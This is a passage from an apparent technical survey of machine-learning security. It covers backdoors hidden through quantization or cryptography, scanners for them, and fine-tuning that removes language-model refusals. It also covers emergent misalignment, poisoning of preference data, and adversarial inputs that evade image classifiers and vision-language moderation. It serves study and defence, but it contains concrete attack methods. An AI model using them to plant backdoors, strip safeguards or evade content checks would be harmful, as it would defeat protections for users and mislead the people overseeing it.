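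A supplier can exploit this rounding, because two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical after it. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes a training loss that penalises the full-precision model for responding to a trigger and the rounded model for failing to respond. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the backdoor worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time after 4-bit rounding. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication with a success rate above 90% at 8 bits.

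*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes backdoors that stay dormant until the default conversion in TFLite or PyTorch Mobile, two common tools, activates them. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that compressing a language model can release harmful behaviour even without a trigger in the input. Li and colleagues describe a related attack in which the customer's own fine-tuning activates the behaviour, though its inventors tested it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. If a customer tests the downloaded file and then compresses or fine-tunes it, the model in use is no longer the one that was tested.

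Compression can also destroy a backdoor that was not designed to survive it. Tanveer applied 4-bit rounding to three models with working backdoors, and none of them produced the attacker's phrase afterwards.

The same rounding can cause accidental damage. If the table in the 4-bit example contained one stray weight of 7, the step would rise to 1, and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 would become zero. Usually the errors are much smaller and partly cancel, like random changes to pixels, so a model that hasn't been tampered with often works almost as well after compression.

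Conversion and configuration can cause faults even when the weights are intact. A conversion program may swap the red and blue channels of a classifier's input images, or a developer may format conversations differently from the ones a language model was trained on. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that benign failures, as well as attacks, can make a model behave normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. Running the same inputs through the original and converted models can reveal such a change if the inputs include those conditions, but it won't show whether the change was deliberate.

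### Malicious code in the file

A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which Microsoft distinguishes from tampering with the model's weights. The malicious code may run as soon as someone loads the model. Conventional malware scanners can look for such code.

They can't recognise a backdoor in the weights, which consists of numbers like all the others and can do harm only through the model's output. If an agent writes a request to delete a file, for example, other software has to carry it out and can refuse. A matching digital fingerprint doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because a dishonest publisher can list the fingerprint of a tampered file.

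### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a supplier can hide some backdoors from every practical test. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

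One theorem applies to any training procedure, but only to testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Like most cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves loans. The supplier adds a component that checks whether the last few digits of an applicant's details are a valid signature on the rest, and approves the loan if they are. The bank could test the model for years without finding a valid signature by chance. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. But the theorem does not guarantee that the component is hidden from someone who examines the model's internals.

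Another theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and it applies to a simple kind of network trained with random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The supplier draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret. Adding a secret vector to the input x shifts each gᵢ·x by about one half plus a whole number, and the whole number doesn't affect the cosine. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. A tester would have to solve the lattice problem to distinguish these gᵢ from numbers drawn honestly.

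Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other, recover this backdoor's secret and use it on any other input. The theorem also doesn't cover large language models, whose training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive that kind of training.

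These methods work only if the supplier controls the weights or the random numbers. Poisoned labels alone cannot hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* supports this with tests on four language models, in which neither the attack nor the defence did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages a model's answers over several slightly altered copies of each input. This cancels the effect of any backdoor that relies on smaller changes to the input than the defence makes, but a supplier who knows the size of the defence's changes can design a backdoor that needs larger ones. Customers could also demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program, but that proof would also have to cover the random numbers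 used in training.

### Scanning downloaded models

Most real backdoors are probably much cruder, so scanning can still be useful. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Working backwards to find a trigger was slower but arguably more successful.

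Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to look for triggers. It prompts a model with the markers that normally open a conversation, collects fragments of training data from the replies and tests them as possible triggers. An approximate trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to incomplete versions of their trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's detection figures.

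Other scanners check for different signs. Tanveer's scanner combines tests of rare tokens with measurements of the model's internal activity. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. For models that handle both images and text, *EntropyScan* (2026) measures how widely attention spreads over an image.

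| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Tanveer, "backdoored" verdicts only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |
| Tanveer, including "suspicious" | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 |
| Language model reading weight changes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| EntropyScan | 97.3% of 96 | 0 of 96 |

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms. Even if it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of 13. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on the same models that appear in the table, so it may do worse on new ones.

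Small false alarm rates also matter when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 downloadable models has a backdoor, and someone scans 100,000 of them with the accuracy of the language model in the table. The scan would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,185 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct.

A backdoor detector's error rates can change with how developers train the models it checks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that caught every backdoor in its tests but flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed the false alarms. Attackers can also adapt. Li and colleagues describe PEFTGuard, a scanner with nearly perfect results on 13,300 adapters. It detected none of the adapters from a later attack that put poisoned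 weights only where they mattered least to the adapter's normal task.

A scan that finds nothing does not show that a model is clean. A trigger may be a meaning or a circumstance rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text related to the backdoor, so a scanner that relied on such leaks would have had little evidence. The agent in *SilentCall* sent out login credentials only when the system date was in 2026. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is useless if the harmful behaviour has none.

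A positive result does not show that anyone intended harm. Some developers plant harmless triggers as fingerprints to prove that they own a model. Reese and colleagues also found "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts like planted triggers. The language model that caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates flagged only one when its instructions said that the change they all made, redirecting users to a different web address, was intended.

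A model is still unsafe to use after its developer finds a backdoor in it. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The developer would usually do better to discard the model and start again from a copy with a known origin.

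## Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards, on purpose or by accident

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and anyone who fine-tunes it afterwards can undo that training, deliberately or by accident. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the answers in the new data. That loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to any other request, so the model keeps refusing harmful requests only if the updates happen not to change that behavior.

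Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data chosen to remove a model's safeguards, while benign fine-tuning uses harmless data. In both cases, a customer uploads a file and the same program processes it, so researchers can compare deliberate and accidental weakening of safeguards while changing little except the data.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Both models are now long out of date. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

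The fine-tuning data was of three kinds. The first paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The second consisted of ten examples, none of them toxic, that taught the model to describe itself as an assistant that always obeys. The third consisted of ordinary public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
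|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples, 10 passes | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, one pass | Not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama on them took five gradient steps. As with wrong labels, a few examples chosen to cause damage did far more of it than a large amount of data not chosen for that purpose.

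Training settings also mattered. Three passes over the identity examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to only 7.3%. When Llama was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made it less safe, so a customer who chooses these settings carelessly can do more accidental damage.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

Qi and colleagues suggested that benign fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training. If so, the model might lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Studies published in 2026 suggest that it usually keeps this ability but stops acting on it.

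Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training adds a route from this representation to a refusal. On their account, benign fine-tuning disrupts the end of this route. After they fine-tuned all the parameters of two models on 100 Alpaca examples, compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

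The damage was easy to repair, which suggests that the models had not forgotten much. Training on ten examples of refusals brought compliance back to 0%. Starting every reply with a fixed apology cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama with extra safety training. But an apology could also make a model refuse harmless requests, so this result is weaker evidence that the model still recognised harm.

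To find where the route breaks, Guo and colleagues measured how sharply small weight changes would affect the model's refusals. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after the benign training, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. For the first word of the answer, they also calculated a refusal margin, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word. Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost margin. This result is only weak evidence of where the fault began, because the model computes its first word directly from that state.

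In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of those models that had undergone benign fine-tuning. This tested whether the information the probes relied on survived in its original form, since retrained probes might have detected it in a new form.

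They measured how well each probe separated the two kinds of request:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

The ratio of d′ after fine-tuning to d′ before it measures how much of the separation the model retained. At the last token of the user's request, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

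The probes gave a different result a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that software inserts before the answer. The median share retained was 0.38 in the 84 versions whose compliance had risen by at least ten percentage points, compared with 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those a model complied with had moved the furthest.

Cao and colleagues locate the change in a different place from Guo's group. The versions with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. Both findings could be right, because one concerns the sensitivity of the weights and the other concerns the model's internal state. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusals. Their probes performed worse on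 requests from unfamiliar sources, where the median share retained at the request was 0.84 in the weakened versions.

Harmful fine-tuning leaves a similar trace. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes of their later layers still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. The team fitted new probes after the fine-tuning, so the test is less strict than Cao's. Even so, an investigator who finds that a model recognises harm but no longer refuses cannot conclude that someone attacked it.

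### Innocent requests that the model had refused

Safety training also makes models refuse some harmless requests, often because the wording resembles something dangerous. Training a model to answer these requests replaces refusals with answers, as harmful fine-tuning does. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also leads models to answer harmful requests.

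One attack alters ordinary requests so that a model is more likely to refuse them, then pairs them with the original harmless answers for fine-tuning. A content filter flagged none of the examples. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 2.82 out of 5 on one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.13 after training on the unaltered examples and 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones.

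The change spread only when the model initially refused many of the training requests and had no easy way to recognise them as special cases. When the altered requests shared an obvious surface cue, the model initially refused 94% of them, but after training it complied with only 5% of harmful requests. Without the cue, it initially refused 91% of the altered requests and later complied with 69% of harmful ones. With a weaker alteration and no cue, it initially refused 33% and later complied with 11%. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between 5% and 69% is large.

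The same thing could happen by accident. If a model keeps refusing a poison control centre's questions about overdoses, the centre has good reason to train it on those questions paired with helpful answers. The medical vocabulary might act as a cue that confines the change to medicine, but Wang and colleagues did not test data of this kind.

### How much damage ordinary data does

All of these studies of benign data include Alpaca, but their results conflict. The table adds a test by Li and colleagues, whose survey of fine-tuning attacks and defences includes experiments on small open models.

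| Study | Model | Training | Harmful compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All parameters, 100 examples | 6.2%, 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 6.2%, 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 6.2%, 44.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA adapter, 1,600 examples from Alpaca or two similar datasets | 0.7%, 34% to 59% |
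| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 18%, 5% |

The training method explains part of the difference. Training all of Llama's parameters on 100 examples also cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training on 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Many customers would notice that such a model was broken and discard it, so the most dramatic figures probably overstate the risk from careful benign fine-tuning.

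The studies also used different harmful requests and different ways to judge the answers. Li's group counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, so an answer that apologised and then helped could be counted as a refusal. These differences don't fully explain why the same kind of data made one model more compliant and another less.

The type of training data also matters. In Cao's experiments, fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 adapter-trained versions of seven models, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, in which training on mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points, so two customers could run the same fine-tuning and only one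 get an unsafe model.

An attack can also use harmless data, in which a reviewer would find nothing objectionable. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a model repeatedly on ten harmless questions and answers until it overfits them. The method reduced the refusal rate from 74% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

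A model with weakened refusals helps a user who asks for something harmful. Emergent misalignment is a broader problem, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

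The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not cause it. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and what it implied about its author seemed to matter. One explanation is that the model treats undisclosed flaws as evidence that it should write like a malicious person, and then does so on every subject.

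Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by looking for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished speakers described as reckless from those described as careful. The pattern was similar across four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful training. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked too much to identify the cause of the misalignment. The security-course version also did not reduce misaligned answers in this model, with rates of 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary insecure code.

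This misalignment is also less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models. Those two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, were the biggest chat models from the largest model families. Three other models showed it in one run. The misalignment usually began after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

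*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour varied across questions and that a model's internal activity before training partly predicted it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that supporters of competing explanations have used different data and models, so nobody has been able to test the explanations against each other.

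A software company could cause emergent misalignment by accident if it trained a model on its own code without knowing it was full of security holes. An attacker could upload the same code to cause it on purpose. Early stopping would help in both cases, but only if the person running the training wanted to prevent the problem.

### Poisoned answers and preferences

An attacker who contributes to a model's fine-tuning data can also make the model refuse too often. Li and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers in the Alpaca dataset with ones designed to encourage refusals. Three small models fine-tuned on this data refused 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions. A developer could accidentally cause similar damage by adding too many cautious examples.

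Preference data, the human comparisons from which a reward model learns to score answers, offers another way in. Reward models commonly use the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 95% of the time, the best-fitting reward for the refusal is log(95/5), or about 2.9, higher than for the harmful answer. If one comparison in ten is then reversed at random, the observed preference falls to 86% and the gap to about 1.8. The refusal still wins.

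An attacker can concentrate false comparisons on one subject. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one kind of harmful request, and 950 of those favour refusing. If the attacker adds just over 900 false comparisons favouring the harmful answer, most comparisons on that subject will favour it, though the false ones make up only about 0.9% of the data. Reversing 0.9% of all comparisons at random would change only about nine of the original 1,000.

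A real attack might need more false comparisons, because the reward model also learns from similar requests and the language model still has to learn to give the answers that the reward model scores highly. Honest raters can cause a similar bias if many of them mark down refusals on the same subject because they dislike being lectured. A company that trains on its users' ratings may receive both malicious and honest votes against refusals, and it can't tell the motive from a single vote.

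### Defences against the wrong attack

A defence that preserves refusals when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data may do little against an attacker. Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA, which restricts an adapter's changes to directions that should not affect safety. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, both protected models refused 99% of harmful requests. When the training data included 250 harmful examples, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 16% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 12%, compared with 4% and 6% without the defence.

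Li and colleagues then tried five pairings in which the attack and the defence belonged to different phases of fine-tuning.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Removing suspect weights afterwards | Success rate fell from 84% to 44% in one model, but rose from 64% to 98% in another |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Adjusting the adapter towards safe behaviour | Success rate fell by 8 to 26 points in four models, with no change in a fifth |
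| Malicious adapter merged with a useful one | Adjusting the adapter towards safe behaviour | Success rate fell by no more than about 4 points |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Detecting triggers in inputs | Caught at most 2% of triggers with a 5% false alarm rate |
| Backdoor in the numbers that represent words | Three methods of strengthening the model before fine-tuning | Triggers still worked at least 98% of the time |

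Most of the defences failed because each protects certain weights or relies on a certain behaviour, and the attack used something else. For example, strengthening a model's middle layers does not stop an attacker who changes how the model represents individual words. The models had only one to four billion parameters, and several had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which left some defences with little to preserve. The five pairings show that success against one attack is a poor guide to success against another, though they are too few to rule out a defence that works across phases.

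### What a provider could conclude about a customer

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data and test the finished model. Openly harmful data is the clearest warning, but the company may not detect it. In 2023, OpenAI's standard moderation tool flagged only 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers in Qi's file of 100 examples, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted the file. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to judge them, but neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged the identity examples. Even openly harmful data does not prove malice, because a safety team might use it to build a model for testing other systems.

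The subject of fine-tuning data does not reliably predict how much it will weaken a model's safeguards. Tian and colleagues found that general harmful examples weakened a coding model's refusal of malicious code more than harmful examples about code did. A provider could measure how often the original model refuses the requests in the file. In Wang's experiments, as this rate rose from 6% to 88% across four versions of a dataset with identical answers, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. A high rate is a reason to test the finished model carefully, but a legitimate file, such as the poison control centre's, could also have a high rate.

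A provider that tests fine-tuned models without knowing an attacker's trigger can judge the attacker's model to be safer than one weakened by accident. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, as Souly and colleagues later did. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The model trained on Alpaca, without a trigger or any bad intent, gave such answers to 31.8%.

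As with scans for rare backdoors, most warnings can be false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 customers deliberately remove a model's safeguards, while 10% of the others weaken them by accident. The provider would find 1,018 models with weakened refusals, and only about 2% of them would come from attackers.

How the customer adapts would be better evidence of intent. An honest customer will usually accept a safer version that still does the job, while an attacker will probably keep changing the file to get past each new check.

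The provider can also reduce the damage without deciding who caused it. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behaviour to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 500 safe examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. Tian and colleagues' defence keeps the model's responses to eight fixed safety examples close to the original ones throughout training. It reduced attack success by an average of 72 percentage points. A provider can apply such measures to every customer, but someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model without them.

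## Altered inputs to classifiers

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data or weights may still control its inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at inference so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker usually limits the change so that people would still classify the input correctly. A model can also fail without an attacker, as when it misclassifies an ordinary photograph because of fog, blur or an odd camera angle.

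### One step by hand

Take a linear classifier with three inputs and the weights 2, −3 and 1. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) the score is

2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5

An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 moves it against the sign of its weight. That lowers the first and third values and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.3, 0):

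2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0 = −0.1

The answer flips to "stop". Of the eight ways to move all three values up or down by 0.1, only this one takes the score below zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this step into the fast gradient sign method, which works on any network whose gradient the attacker can calculate:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

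Here ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within this limit increases the loss more. On handwritten 3s and 7s, such a classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was a quarter of the brightness range. People can see a change that large, but they can still read the digits. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs misclassified 87% of altered images at ε = 0.1 and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

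A single step works less well on neural networks because the slopes change as the image changes. Raising the limit ε from 2 to 32 on the 255-point brightness scale barely helped the attacker. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, throughout that range.

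### Repeated steps and smallest changes

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. If ε is 0.03 and a pixel has gone from 0.50 to 0.54, Π resets it to 0.53.

The result could depend on where the search starts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this but don't prove it, since an altered image with a much higher loss could exist where the search never reaches.

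Other attacks look for the smallest change that works. The best known is by Carlini and Wagner, who described it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In one version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function f measures how far the target class's score falls short of the highest other score, and is zero once the target wins. The attacker tries several values of c, because a small c gives tiny changes that fail and a large one gives changes bigger than necessary.

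For the three-input classifier, the smallest change by this measure is about (−0.07, +0.11, −0.04), which brings the score exactly to zero. Its length is 0.134, compared with 0.173 for the change of 0.1 in every value. It is shorter because it changes each value in proportion to that value's weight.

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first one's probabilities. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without it. Distillation had made the gradients of the usual loss almost vanish, so the earlier attacks could not use them to find the errors that remained. Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the raw class scores, whose gradients had not vanished.

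### Attacks without the target's gradients

An attacker who can only send inputs and read scores can estimate slopes by experiment. In the three-input example, raising the first value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so its weight is 2. Estimating one gradient this way for a typical colour image would take about 150,000 queries, because every value has to be tested. Practical attacks need far fewer because they randomly change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help.

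Some services return only a label, which usually stays the same when the input changes slightly. An attacker can start from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class and gradually make it more like the original photograph, undoing any step that restores the correct label. The final image looks like the original but still gets the wrong label.

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the altered inputs on a substitute model and may not need to query the target model. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with one network, a differently trained network misclassified 40.9% of them.

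The same approach works on language models that read images. In these models, a network called a vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that attacking the encoder alone is effective on several models and avoids most of the computation needed to attack the whole model. Commercial developers keep their encoders private, but attackers can use CLIP, a family of public encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers.

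Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered each photograph until three CLIP encoders represented it much like an unrelated target picture, such as a market scene. They then asked other models to describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. An attack succeeded if a separate language model rated the similarity of a model's two descriptions above 0.5.

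With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. With a limit of 8/255, it averaged 47.7% on six of them, ranging from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. In a test of content moderation, the attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning did not reliably lower the attack's success rate, which on GPT-5.5 was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high effort.

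Nie and colleagues also ran AnyAttack, an attack from 2025, on the same ten models, and it succeeded only 2.1% of the time. The models would have seemed almost immune to anyone who tested them with AnyAttack alone, so, as with defensive distillation, a failed attack was poor evidence that a model was safe.

### Signs, glasses and a turtle

A change of a few brightness levels rarely survives printing, distance and changing light. Attackers who work with physical objects therefore make larger changes, confine them to part of the object, and choose a pattern that works on average across many views:

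maximise E[log p(target | t(x + δ))]

Here t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting, and p is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Athalye and colleagues used this method in 2017 to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16%, and recognised a turtle in 2%.

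In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames that covered about 6.5% of the pixels in a picture of a face. They used only colours their printer could reproduce and avoided abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. A face recognition network identified one man wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. The attack worked far less often for some other pairings of wearer and target.

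Eykholt and colleagues designed the road sign stickers mentioned earlier, black and white rectangles meant to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier made this error on every photograph taken in the laboratory and on 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Because it misread most frames, a simple vote across frames would not have corrected the error. But the study tested only a classifier working on pictures of signs. A car must also find the sign in a wider scene, and it may have a map that shows where stop signs are.

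### Inputs that waste time and energy

Some attackers want to make a model slow or expensive to run, regardless of the answer it gives. In 2020 Shumailov and colleagues called inputs designed for this "sponge examples". For text, they searched for strings that break into unusually many tokens or produce unusually long outputs, since each output token requires another run of the model. The search needed only measurements of time or energy. It repeatedly selected the inputs that used the most, then combined and altered them.

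"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" reported inputs that increased energy use by 10 to 200 times, with the large increases in language models. Microsoft's online translator took up to six seconds to answer instead of about a millisecond. Image classifiers were much less vulnerable because they do the same calculations for every picture. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an altered image can reduce the number of zeros, but this increases energy use only slightly.

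Some classifiers reduce computation by stopping early once they are confident. In 2020, Hong and colleagues altered images to keep this confidence low. The altered images eliminated 90% to 100% of the computational savings from stopping early. In a system where a small device passes hard images to a remote server, answers took 1.5 to 5 times as long.

A blurred photograph can also keep a classifier's confidence low, and ordinary text takes more computation to process when it is in a language that the software splits into many tokens. Capping the computing time per input limits how much computation both attacks and accidents can use, but it also cuts off some legitimate users.

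### Fog, blur and awkward photographs

Researchers measure accidental failures with test sets that contain particular difficulties. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. They include noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as heavy compression. For each kind, the score is

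100 × (model's total error over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's total error over the same five)

The final score is the average over the 15 kinds. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, a network from 2012, and lower is better.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs, called natural adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues collected pictures from the web and kept ones that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified.

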